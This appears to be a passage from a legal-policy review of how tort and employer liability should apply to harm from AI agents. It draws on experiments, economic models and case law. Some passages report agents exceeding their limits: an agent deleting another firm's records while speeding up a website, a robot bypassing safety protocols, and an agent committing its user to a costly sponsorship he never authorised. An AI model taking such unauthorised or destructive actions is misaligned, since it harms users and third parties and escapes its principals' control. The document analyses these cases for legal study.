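- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for other users. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to speed up his website. It deletes another business's records from the server they share.

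In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. In the second, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

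Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. They did so more often in the cases about the novel and the deleted records, where the company had helped cause the harm. Participants who thought their everyday AI systems had minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI system.

In the second phase, participants could no longer assign blame to the AI system. In the case of the leaked novel, three participants had each given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the remaining shares, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company's share fell.

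Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. If the company should have absorbed that whole share, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%) that had blamed the AI system. If it is acceptable for everyone else's share to rise proportionally, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The second measure excludes two participants who had put all the blame on the AI system, because they left no other shares to scale up. On the first measure, some of the blame reached the victim in 40 judgments.

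The 73% figure is more relevant for a comparison with employees, because an employer absorbs an employee's entire share. But most participants did not blame the AI system at all. Leakage occurred in about 18% of all 389 usable judgments on the first measure and 7% on the second.

### A proposed exception and the limits of the evidence

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users whose careless use or deployment of generative AI together causes an indivisible harm. If a shop and its customer together caused a neighbour $90,000 of such harm, the neighbour could collect all of it from the shop, even if the shop was 20% at fault and the customer had no money. Nevada and Oregon already apply joint and several liability to some kinds of pollution as an exception to their usual rules, and the EU's new product liability rules let victims collect the full amount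 from any one of the liable companies.

The exception would not help a victim who personally takes the blame. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame shifted to the victim alone. It would also not help when a careful shop's agent makes a mistake, because the shop would have no share of fault to start from.

One objection is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim can collect everything from it. The third phase tested this. Among participants who learned about one of the all-or-nothing rules, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. The participants who crossed it usually gave a new reason based on the facts and did not mention the money. One, assuming the company had promised to keep the novel safe, raised its share of the fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe everything.

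This is less reassuring than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues did not tell participants which defendants could pay, so participants had no reason to want a rich company held liable. Taken together, the all-or-nothing rules still moved verdicts about four percentage points in the victim's favour. They also cite an older comparison of real cases, in which juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would have ended the claim.

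The participants were also unlike a real jury. They all had university degrees, read a one-paragraph summary and decided alone. They could first blame the AI system, an option no real verdict form would offer, and jurors without it might blame the company from the start. No version of the experiment replaced the AI system with a human employee.

In every case, the same company built and ran the AI system. The restaurant owner counted as a "user", although he was a business using an AI agent, much like the shop. Shifting blame to him would make AI agents more expensive for firms like his. So the experiment gives good reason to think that some blame for an AI agent's mistakes will fall on someone other than the company behind it, but it cannot show how much the shop would save.

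### The person left nominally in charge

A firm that replaces its clerks often keeps one person to supervise the AI agent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how such a person can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

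Her examples come from older forms of automation. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the operators needed to know the water level, and the control room had no direct indicator of it. In 2009, an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving the pilots less than five minutes to save the plane. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, but the stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and sounded again whenever they began to correct it.

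In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had apparently been streaming a television programme, so she bore some of the blame. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

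Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, but legal liability works differently. The refund desk's supervisor is an employee, so if she carelessly approves a dangerous reply, the shop is vicariously liable for her negligence. Keeping her can therefore restore part of the liability that the shop lost when it replaced its clerks. But if she has only a few seconds for each reply, a reasonable person in her place might also have missed the mistake, in which case she was not negligent. The neighbour would then have to prove that the shop itself was careless in giving her an impossible job, and the shop can point to her as evidence that it supervised its agent.

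### Testing whether an overseer can prevent harm

A job title does not show whether a supervisor has any control, but Colorado's act contains a usable definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the output.

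The definition leaves out the time that review takes. The refund desk handles 100,000 requests a year, or about 400 each working day. One supervisor who reads them all in eight hours has 72 seconds for each. If checking a safety answer against the recall list takes four minutes, she cannot check every reply. But if only 40 requests a day mention smoke, burning or another hazard, she can check the replies to those in under three hours. The system would have to hold each of these replies until she approves it, because if she sees them only after customers do, she can correct mistakes but may be too late to prevent a fire.

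Interface draws a similar lesson from Britain's law on automated vehicles, under which responsibility can return to the person in the vehicle only after adequate time or warning, so a warning at the moment of failure is not enough.

To judge whether the supervisor has enough information, the assessor should check that her screen shows the customer's whole message, the current recall list and the agent's proposed answer. To judge her authority, the assessor should find out whether she can stop the agent without a manager's permission, whether she has ever done so, and whether her pay depends on how many replies she approves.

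The shop can test the reviewer most directly by slipping 50 dangerous answers into her normal queue over several weeks, blocking them all from reaching customers, and counting how many she stops. If she stops 45, she is a real safeguard, but if she stops only five, the shop should not count her as one when it estimates the agent's expected harm, and nobody should treat her as the person in control.

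### Whether the developer or the expert should pay

Even a capable overseer needs a reason to check an AI system's work. De Chiara and colleagues model an expert, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system's recommendation to choose between a safe option and a risky one. She can pay to check the recommendation, but checking catches only some of the errors. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but its customers cannot see whether it has done so. De Chiara and colleagues compare a rule that makes the expert pay for harm with one that makes the developer pay if the expert followed the system's recommendation.

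Let q be the chance that the risky option turns out harmful and ρ the chance that the AI system is reliable. A reliable system is always right, and an unreliable one guesses at random and is right half the time, so the overall chance of a correct recommendation is ρ + (1 − ρ)/2, or (1 + ρ)/2. After a favourable recommendation, the chance that the risky option is safe rises from 1 − q to:

β = (1 + ρ)(1 − q) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − q) + (1 − ρ)q]

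One illustration in the paper becomes easier to follow with its values read as thousands of dollars. An operation is worth $4,000 to a doctor but has a 30% chance of doing a patient $20,000 of harm, which would also cost her $4,000 in reputation. Checking costs $200 and catches 80% of the system's unreliable answers. If the system is reliable 60% of the time, a favourable recommendation cuts the chance of harm from 30% to about 10%. Her expected gain is then:

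| Who pays for the harm | If she does not check | If she checks |
|---|---:|---:|
| The doctor | $1,677 | $2,303 |
| The developer | $3,613 | $2,690 |

A user checks an AI agent's work if she has to pay for the harm it causes, and skips the check if the developer pays. But if the user pays, the developer has no reason to improve the agent, because customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see.

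Whether it is better to make the doctor or the developer liable depends on how accurate the system already is. Under the paper's formulas and its assumed cost of improving accuracy, the total gain to doctor and developer, after paying for all harm, is $1,428 per case if the doctor is liable and $1,380 if the developer is. If the system starts out reliable 70% of the time, developer liability gives the larger gain, $1,781 compared with $1,736. De Chiara and colleagues prove that, in general, making the expert liable can be better only where it leads her to check and checking is worth its cost. Once the system is accurate enough, making the developer liable is always better.

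A third rule would make the expert liable unless she had checked. She might then check only to protect herself, even when checking was a waste of money, and a court would need proof that she had checked. If nobody is liable, the expert checks too little and the developer does not invest. American negligence law comes close to leaving nobody liable when a careful shop's agent makes an unforeseeable mistake.

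The model supports keeping an expert while the AI system still makes many errors and she can catch them with little effort. She always makes the final decision in the model, so it does not compare her with an AI agent that works alone. It also assumes that she can pay for the harm. An employed supervisor usually cannot, so the liability would have to fall on her employer, who would then have to give her enough time to check the system's work and a reason to do it.

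The results also suggest that firms could dismiss their experts too early. If the developer pays for the harm, only the possible $4,000 loss to her reputation restrains the doctor in the model. A clinic that replaced her with an AI agent would save her salary and the cost of checking, but it would lose that restraint unless the harm damaged its own reputation as much.

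## Testing whether firms reorganise work to avoid liability

A clinic that replaces its doctor with an AI agent saves a salary and may also stop paying for some of the harm its patients suffer. Diamantis (2022) claims in the abstract of *Employed Algorithms* that some corporations have "already discovered this legal loophole" and are rapidly automating to limit their liability risk.

The abstract presents this as a fact but names no company. A year earlier, Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, predicted that businesses would automate to avoid liability, even where automation would not otherwise be profitable. The supporting footnote cites only a remark by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, that he did not want a "commercial race to the bottom" and that law was needed. The remark comes from a newspaper article about AI ethics and does not mention anyone automating to avoid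 lawsuits. Diamantis gives a good reason to look for this behaviour, but the remark is very weak evidence that it happens.

### Why a firm's own explanation is not enough

The shop saves $70,000 a year by switching its refund desk to the AI agent. Of that, $60,000 is lower operating cost and only $10,000 is lower damages, so the manager could honestly say the shop switched to save on wages. But the shop would keep the clerks if it had to pay for all the harm the agent causes, so the liability rule decides the outcome even though nobody at the shop is trying to avoid liability.

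A change in the law provides better evidence. If liability changes in some places but not in others, while wages and technology develop similarly, researchers can compare how firms in each place organise their work. Economists have done this for contractors, subsidiaries and temporary workers.

### Handing dangerous work to a smaller firm

A large company can try to escape liability by giving its dangerous work to a small firm that could not pay the damages. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied hazards that cause disease many years after a worker's exposure, a delay that gives companies plenty of time to reorganise before claims arrive. They analysed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations in risky industries. They estimated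 that the incentive to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the whole economy by roughly 20%.

That is a very large effect to infer from the number of new firms, because the count doesn't show which of them took over dangerous work from a larger company. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) cites two studies that looked at company behaviour more closely. One found that firms were more likely to split up their production when they faced more liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials. The other found that large petrochemical companies paid contractors to train and supervise some of their workers, although the companies could often have done it better themselves. A shop might similarly avoid supervising its AI agent closely if doing so made the shop easier to sue.

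But Brooks found that large oil companies shipped more of their own oil when their liability for spills rose. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then raised federal liability for spills and allowed states to set their own rules, and 20 of the 23 coastal states put no limit on what a company could owe. Industry observers predicted that the big oil companies would leave the shipping to operators with old ships and few assets. Instead, the share of domestic waterborne crude oil that about 20 large oil companies carried themselves rose from 29% in 1989 to 62% in 1990, and to 67% by 1992.

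Brooks explains this with a simple model, illustrated here in dollars. A shipment is worth $100 unless there is an accident, which does $1,000 of damage. Spending $10 on safety instead of $2 cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An oil company that ships its own oil and must pay for any accident does best by spending $10, and expects a profit of $79. A contractor with only $500 in assets spends $2, because it can pay for only half the damage. The two firms then expect a combined profit of $86, and the victims of an accident bear the other half of the damage.

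Suppose there is a chance, q, that a court will make the oil company pay whatever the contractor cannot. The joint profit falls to $86 − $10q, so using the contractor is more profitable only if q is below 70%. If the damage from an accident doubles to $2,000, the oil company's profit from doing the work itself falls to $69 and the joint profit with a contractor becomes $86 − $30q. Contracting out is then more profitable only if q is below about 57%. Greater liability can therefore discourage outsourcing, because the oil company might have to pay for accidents caused by a contractor that it cannot trust to be careful.

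Tanker shipments in Britain, which had no similar change in the law, support this explanation. Between 1989 and 1990, the amount of crude oil the large companies carried rose by 114% in the United States but only 12% in Britain, where the increase had disappeared by 1991.

The timing is odd, however, because the act became law only in August 1990. If the large companies' share had stayed at 29% until then, they could not have reached 62% for the year even by carrying all the crude oil shipped in the remaining months. Their share of American tanker capacity also hardly changed until 1993. They may have acted early and hired other owners' ships, but a change in how the data identified each ship's operator could also explain some of the jump.

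Some oil companies tried to distance themselves from the risk. Ashland sold its tanker business on the Great Lakes because of the new law, and Texaco took its name off its 31 tankers. Exxon's shipping subsidiary became Sea-River. Exxon partly attributed this change to the law but denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

The important part of Brooks's model for AI agents is q. If a contractor's crew is negligent, a court may find a reason to make the oil company pay, for example because the company controlled the work. When a careful shop's AI agent makes a mistake, there may be no negligent person, so the shop faces less risk of liability. The shop can also pay for less of the harm without finding a contractor with no money, while keeping the refund desk, its customers and the profits.

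A death at a car plant shows how hard it can be to find someone at fault. In 2015 an assembly robot bypassed its safety protocols, entered an area it should not have entered, and killed Wanda Holbrook, a worker there. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis explains that he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her, as he could have if a person had done it. He had to find an earlier careless act that had led to her death. The case was still in court in November 2020.

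Reputation may restrain firms in both settings. Customers will blame the shop for a dangerous answer whether a clerk or an AI agent wrote it, just as the public would blame a well-known oil company for a spill from a hired tanker.

### Keeping the work but spending less on safety

A firm that gains protection from liability may take less care without reorganising. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied American companies whose subsidiaries caused industrial pollution. Federal courts in different regions had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. In 1998 the Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which gave parents more protection in regions where they had had less. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries affected by the decision with others, before and after it.

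Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9% because the companies invested less in equipment that reduces pollution. Akey and Appel found no evidence that the companies produced more or moved production between plants. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts. In a March 2018 draft, Akey and Appel put the increase at 10%. They also found that the decision raised the share prices of the most exposed parent companies by more than 1%, so investors seem to have valued the protection.

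This suggests that counting only the clerks AI agents replace could miss other responses to weaker liability. A shop that already uses an AI agent might test it less or check fewer of its replies. That response is probably smaller under negligence law, because a shop that cuts its testing can lose its defence. The polluting companies had no such defence to lose, because clean-up liability does not depend on carelessness. The risk that shops will cut precautions for AI agents is greater where courts cannot easily observe those precautions.

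### Replacing employees with temporary workers

The closest parallel to replacing clerks with AI agents comes from the law on dismissing employees. American employers could traditionally dismiss a worker at any time and for any reason. Between 1973 and 1995, nearly every state limited this right, mostly through court decisions. In a 1980 Michigan case, an employee won because an internal handbook said that the company dismissed people only for just cause. The court treated the handbook as part of his contract, although he hadn't known about it when he was hired.

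Such claims could be expensive. In one set of California cases of this kind, employees won about half the time, with a median award of $268,000. An employer could avoid the risk by using workers from a temporary staffing agency, who would have little basis for claiming that they had been promised a permanent job.

States recognised these implied contracts in different years, so Autor (2003), in *Outsourcing at Will*, could compare the growth of temporary staffing in states that had recognised them with growth in states that had not, allowing for each state's usual level and trend. Recognition raised temporary employment by about 16% when he counted every state equally, but only about 7% when he gave more weight to larger states. Temporary employment showed little unusual growth in the two years before a ruling, which suggests that the courts were not simply responding to a boom in temporary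 work. In year-by-year estimates, the increase reached about 22% after four years, though the margin of error includes zero. Autor concluded that the rulings added between 365,000 and 530,000 temporary workers by 2000.

Courts also created other exceptions, including a ban on dismissing someone for reporting a crime. A firm that used agency workers could still be liable under these exceptions, so Autor expected them to have little effect on temporary staffing. He found no clear effect once he accounted for state trends. This makes his main result more convincing, because employers turned to temporary workers where doing so reduced their liability. If firms respond to AI agents in the same way, replacement should increase most in work where a person's carelessness could injure someone, and least in hiring, where the employer is liable for a discriminatory effect whether a person or an AI agent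 does the work.

Autor also cites interviews in which factory managers said they used temporary workers partly to avoid legal trouble. Similar statements from companies that had replaced people with AI agents would support Diamantis's claim much better than a general remark about a race to the bottom.

The comparison has limits. Dismissal law concerns what an employer owes its own workers, whereas the liability advantage concerns harm to outsiders. A temporary worker is also a person whose negligence can make a company liable. Temporary workers were less common in occupations where employees needed a lot of training. One manager said temporary workers could take orders, but the company would never use them to deal with dissatisfied customers, which is what a refund desk does. A shop can give an AI agent its manuals and customer records on the first day, so the need for training may matter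 less for AI.

A study of how liability to customers affects firms' use of AI agents would also have to separate out any savings on unfair dismissal claims, since a firm faces no such claim from an AI agent it stops using.

### When liability delays adoption

Liability can also slow the use of AI. A firm that does not know how courts will treat its agent's mistakes may wait for other firms to find out, and it may overestimate the danger. Autor notes that professional journals in the 1980s often exaggerated when they warned employers about dismissal claims. Similar warnings from law firms could deter the use of AI agents, even if the actual risk of losing in court were small.

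Asking firms what they would do under a new law is an unreliable way to test whether they would reorganise work to avoid liability. After the 1990 oil spill law, several shipping and oil companies announced that they would stop sending tankers to American ports. Brooks reports that most tanker companies stayed, and that Shell and the French company Elf Aquitaine continued to charter ships to the United States despite suggesting they would stop. A firm that opposes a liability bill has a reason to say the bill would force it to abandon AI. A survey is more useful if researchers can check each firm's answers against what it later did.

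Such research needs to consider doctors separately. A doctor who uses an AI system as an assistant remains liable for her own malpractice. If she follows its advice to depart from usual practice and the patient is harmed, she may even be easier to sue, which gives her a reason to wait until her colleagues use it too. But her clinic might reduce its liability costs by replacing her with AI. Evidence that malpractice law makes doctors cautious about using AI would therefore not show that the law makes clinics slow to replace them.

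### Why job losses do not answer the question

Job-loss figures do not show whether the shop in the earlier example replaced its refund clerks to save wages or would have kept them if it had to pay for all the harm its AI agent caused. The figures also leave out harm from work that people never did. When the shop let customers ask the agent about their old appliances, the harm that the shop did not pay for rose, but nobody lost a job.

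Comparing automation rates across occupations would also fail to establish whether firms reorganise work to avoid liability. If firms automated data entry faster than nursing, the difference would be weak evidence for or against a liability motive, because data entry causes fewer injuries but is also easier to automate.

### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would compare tasks across states before and after a change in deployers' liability. If several states passed a law making firms pay for all physical harm caused by their AI agents, researchers could use customer service software records to measure the share of safety complaints that AI agents handled without a person. They could compare this with the share for delivery questions, because a wrong answer about a parcel rarely injures anyone.

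| Share handled by AI agents (invented) | Before the law | After the law | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety complaints, states with the law | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Safety complaints, other states | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Delivery questions, states with the law | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Delivery questions, other states | 70% | 81% | +11 |

Use of AI agents for safety complaints grew by 8 points less in the states with the law than in the states without it. For delivery questions it grew by 1 point less, which suggests that AI use was growing slightly more slowly in those states anyway. Subtracting that point leaves an estimated effect of 7 points. AI use still rose in the states with the law after it passed, so looking at those states alone could hide the effect.

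The researchers would need several years of data from before the law changed, because states may pass such laws when AI use is already growing unusually fast. In Autor's study, for example, the exception that protected employees who reported crimes seemed to raise temporary employment by about 14%, but the increase disappeared when he allowed for existing state trends. The researchers would also need more than one or two states with the new law, since anything else that changed in a single state could explain the result.

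A national retailer that uses the same AI agent everywhere might change it in every state after one state passes a law, so a comparison between states would understate the law's effect. Researchers could study local firms separately, or compare retailers by how many of their customers live in states with the law. They should also record whether firms' insurance excludes harm from AI, because an exclusion can discourage adoption without any change in the law.

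Recent legal changes are poor tests. California's AB 316 removed a defence that no defendant had yet used successfully, so it may not have changed what firms expect to pay. Colorado's new act concerns discrimination, where using an AI agent does little to reduce a firm's liability. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, notes that the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* had applied for more than a hundred jobs but sued the software company, not the employers. A victory for him could make screening software more expensive, but it would leave the employers' own duties unchanged. He is also suing under federal laws that apply in every state, so researchers could not compare states with and without them.

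Besides measuring whether firms replace people with AI agents, researchers could measure safety by recording how often firms test the agents, how many of the agents' replies a person checks, and how many customers suffer harm.

Even a well-designed study might find no effect on replacement while much of the harm went uncompensated. In the refund desk example, making the shop pay for all of the agent's harm would change its choice only if the agent cost between $390,000 and $510,000 a year to run. If the cost fell to $300,000, the shop would use the agent under either rule, but under the existing rule other people would still bear $120,000 of expected harm a year.

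## Applying employer liability to AI agents

A shop is liable for injuries caused by a clerk's careless reply even if the shop itself was careful. If the same reply comes from an AI agent that the shop chose and supervised properly, the shop is usually not liable. The most direct correction would be to make the shop liable for the agent as it is for the clerk. A legislature could pass such a rule, and Diamantis thinks American judges might adopt it on their own, since judges created respondeat superior, the existing rule for employees.

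Under the labour model that Diamantis sets out in *Employed Algorithms*, a corporation employs an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. If an employed algorithm caused harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had caused it, and victims and prosecutors could use the existing rules on employees.

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) bases a similar rule on fairness to victims. Deployers would pay for the wrongful harm their machines cause in the course of deployment, much as employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of employment. The machine could commit a wrong on the deployer's behalf without becoming a legal person that someone could sue.

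A rule can use the language of employment without changing what the shop has to pay. In his earlier article, *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis proposed attributing only an algorithm's acts to the company, so a victim would still have had to prove that the company was at fault. That would not help the customer of a careful shop. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) concludes that most available models of vicarious liability for algorithms fail his criteria, which include good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption.

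### Who counts as the employer

For Diamantis, control means the power to prevent harm. The main signs of control are the powers to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions and shut it down. No single power is decisive, and a company can hold one indirectly, for example if it has enough commercial influence to make another company change the software.

He requires both control and benefit because either test alone would cover too much. A social media company controls its platform, but it would be unfair to hold the company automatically liable whenever a user used the platform to steal someone's identity. Businesses that use Google's search engine benefit from it, but it would make little sense to hold them, rather than Google, liable for harm the search engine caused.

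The table applies the two tests to three ways of using an AI agent.

| Arrangement | Who has control | Who benefits | Likely employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop builds and runs its own refund agent | The shop | The shop, which saves on wages | The shop |
| The shop rents the agent from a developer | The shop can block replies and stop using the agent; the developer can redesign and update it | The shop saves on wages, and the developer earns fees | Often both, depending on the powers each one has |
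| A customer uses a personal AI agent to ask for a refund | The customer can instruct and stop the agent; the developer has the other powers | The customer saves time, and the developer earns fees | The developer, if anyone |

Employer liability is easiest to apply to an in-house agent. Such an agent resembles Uber's self-driving test car, which Uber designed, monitored and modified, and could override or stop.

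Liability is harder to assign when a company rents an agent, as the death of the factory worker Wanda Holbrook shows. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, benefited from the robot that killed her but apparently had not designed it, and public information does not show whether it could have modified or stopped the robot. If it could not, Diamantis would seek to hold liable whichever company could. If no company could, Holbrook's husband might have a claim against Ventra Ionia because one of its employees had authorised the use of such a robot.

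Suppose the appliance shop writes its rented agent's instructions, supplies the recall list, and can block any reply or switch the agent off. That looks like substantial control, even though the shop cannot retrain the model. If the developer instead sets the instructions and sends replies straight to customers, the shop is more like a business using a search engine. The shop might choose the second arrangement to avoid liability, just as an oil company can avoid liability by agreeing not to control a petrol station.

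The philosopher Matthew Oliver, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that under a control test operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Diamantis opposes a fixed checklist for a related reason, since companies could divide up their powers to fall just outside it. But under a flexible test, the parties have to gather evidence about each company's powers, and nobody can be sure in advance who will pay.

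A statute could reduce both problems by presuming that a firm controls any agent it uses in its business. The firm could rebut the presumption by proving that it had no practical way to get the power to prevent the harm. A shop that had declined a version of the agent with an off switch could not prove this.

The labour model applies to corporations, so the customer with a personal agent would not become an employer. The developer might count as the agent's employer because it controls the agent and profits from it. But if the customer told the agent to send the shop a forged receipt, the case would be closer to that of the misused social media platform, and the customer should be held responsible for the fraud.

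### Keeping the duty of care the same

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that, in general, nobody should get a "reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This principle underlies employer-style liability. For example, a firm that used an AI agent to manage a client's money would owe the client the same high standard of care and loyalty as a human adviser would.

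Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards, which measure conduct against an outside benchmark and ignore what the actor was thinking. Negligence law already works this way for people. A driver who did his best is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have done better. Where a law requires intent, they would have courts either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or require reasonable care from the people who design and use it.

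They argue for dropping the intent requirement because it mainly protects human freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because otherwise people might be afraid to criticise politicians. An AI program has no such freedom to protect and no fear of being sued. This argument is persuasive for the program itself, but fear of lawsuits could still lead the company behind it to withdraw a useful service.

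A 2023 US Senate bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, took a similar approach to securities law. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind, but protected firms that had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under such a rule, a bank could be liable for its trading program's use of inside information even if no employee knew about it.

However, the method Ayres and Balkin use in their examples would not always satisfy their principle. When a language model falsely says that someone committed crimes, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would be liable if they had been negligent in designing or training it. A careful company could therefore avoid liability for a false statement that would have made it liable if an employee had written it. To treat the company the same in both cases,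 a court has to judge the agent's reply as well as the precautions behind it.

### Deciding when an AI agent was negligent

An AI agent's lack of a mind is less of an obstacle in negligence than in fraud. Huberman explains that negligence law evaluates people's outward actions without judging their character or how much they cared about others. A court could therefore ask whether a clerk who had the same information and sent the same reply would have been careless.

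The harder problem is choosing the benchmark, because people and AI agents make different mistakes. Suppose a customer writes that her scooter's battery has "gone a bit puffy", and the AI agent replies that the change is cosmetic. Most similar agents would say the same, but any sensible clerk would realise that the battery was swelling and might catch fire. Now suppose the agent has access to 100,000 old complaints, 30 of which describe the same burning smell from a heater that is not yet on the recall list, and it misses the pattern. A clerk could not have found it, but most AI agents would have.

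| Benchmark | The agent misjudges the swollen battery | The agent misses the pattern in old complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable person in the clerk's job | Negligent | Not negligent |
| An average professional, such as a product safety engineer | Negligent | Negligent if engineers normally search old complaints |
| A comparable AI agent | Not negligent | Negligent |

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues for using the human benchmark as a guide, since AI systems are entering areas where human behaviour has set the norm. This benchmark fits employer liability best, because the shop pays for an agent's mistake when it would have paid for the same mistake by a clerk. Its weakness is that it never requires an AI agent to do better than a person, even where that would be easy.

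A professional benchmark makes sense when an AI agent does a professional's job. According to Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*, American agency law requires agents to use the skill that agents normally use in similar circumstances, and takes account of any special skills they have. Applying that rule to AI would set a higher standard for specialised systems than for general-purpose ones. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe. Courts could prevent this by basing the standard on the job. A clinic that used a general-purpose agent to diagnose patients would then have to meet a doctor's standard, just as it would with a specialised one.

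Comparing an agent only with other AI agents would excuse any mistake they all make. For a new task, there may also be too few other agents for a useful comparison.

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes combining the human and AI benchmarks. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the average for all the people and AI systems doing the same kind of activity. Suppose people answer 900,000 safety complaints and cause 90 injuries, while AI agents answer 100,000 and cause five. The combined rate is 95 injuries per million complaints, so an agent that causes 70 per million is not negligent. If AI agents later answer 900,000 of the complaints and people answer 100,000, at the same injury rates, the combined rate falls to 55 per million. The agent that causes 70 per million is then negligent, although its own injury rate has not changed.

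This standard would become stricter as AI agents improved, and it would work even when there were few of them. But an injury count doesn't measure how serious the injuries are, so an AI agent could still pass if it made mistakes less often than the clerks but did much more harm with each one. Courts could count the cost of the harm instead, although it would rarely be possible to detect the risk of a very large loss from one shop's records.

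The combined standard also treats human workers and AI agents differently. If an excellent clerk makes one careless mistake in ten years, the shop pays for it. An AI agent with an equally good record would never count as negligent, so the shop would pay for none of its mistakes. The standard is better suited to deciding whether the shop should have used the agent at all than to replacing vicarious liability.

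Juries normally decide whether conduct was reasonable, but Lawfare, an American publication on law and policy, notes that a legislature can decide in advance that some conduct is unreasonable. For example, a statute could provide that telling a customer to keep using a recalled heater is always negligent, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the message.

### Abbott's case for negligence

*The Reasonable Computer*, a 2018 paper by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott, proposed that courts judge some computers' actions much as they judge people's. If an autonomous computer was safer than a reasonable person, its supplier would be liable only when the computer's act was negligent, rather than under the strict liability that usually applies to defective products. Abbott worried that holding machines to a stricter rule than people would discourage firms from adopting machines that were safer.

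Suppose an AI agent at the refund desk has only a 0.1% chance a year of causing the $12 million loss, so its expected harm is $42,000, and it costs $500,000 to operate. Using the agent costs society $542,000, compared with $560,000 for using clerks. If the shop had to pay for all the agent's harm but only for harm caused by its clerks' negligence, the agent would cost it $542,000 and the clerks $540,000, so it would keep the clerks. If a negligence standard made it pay for only half of the agent's large losses, the agent would cost it $536,000 and it would switch to the agent.

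Abbott's argument is therefore sound when the machine is safer. It doesn't justify leniency towards the agent in the main example, which causes $150,000 of expected harm a year compared with the clerks' $60,000. A court would also struggle to tell whether an agent is safer than the people it replaced, since even the agent in the example would probably go ten years without a large loss.

Abbott would go further once machines had become safer than people. In Huberman's summary, courts would compare people with a "reasonable robot" to discourage them from doing work that machines do more safely. A refund clerk's innocent mistake could then count as negligence because a computer would have avoided it. If this made the shop pay for all the harm its clerks cause, using them would cost it $20,000 more a year. That would give the shop a useful incentive to switch to the agent if the agent were safer,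 but a harmful one if the shop and the court had underestimated a rare risk.

### When an AI agent departs from its instructions

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do, so a liability rule for AI agents needs a limit like the scope of employment. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) develops one from how courts treat employees who leave their work to attend to personal business.

In one case Yao considers, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent struck a deal with a Swiss businessman that committed Heyneman to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). When Heyneman said he could not afford it, the organisers threatened to keep him out, and attending eventually cost him almost 4,000 euros.

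Yao would have courts use the agent's log to find out whether a person set an overall goal, whether the agent's recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful act, and whether the act was within the agent's permissions. Courts would also check whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as a large financial commitment, without asking for confirmation. The sponsorship was an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal. If an agent instead replaced the goal with a new one, Yao would treat this as a "computational frolic". The user would no longer be liable for its conduct, and the developer would face strict product liability.

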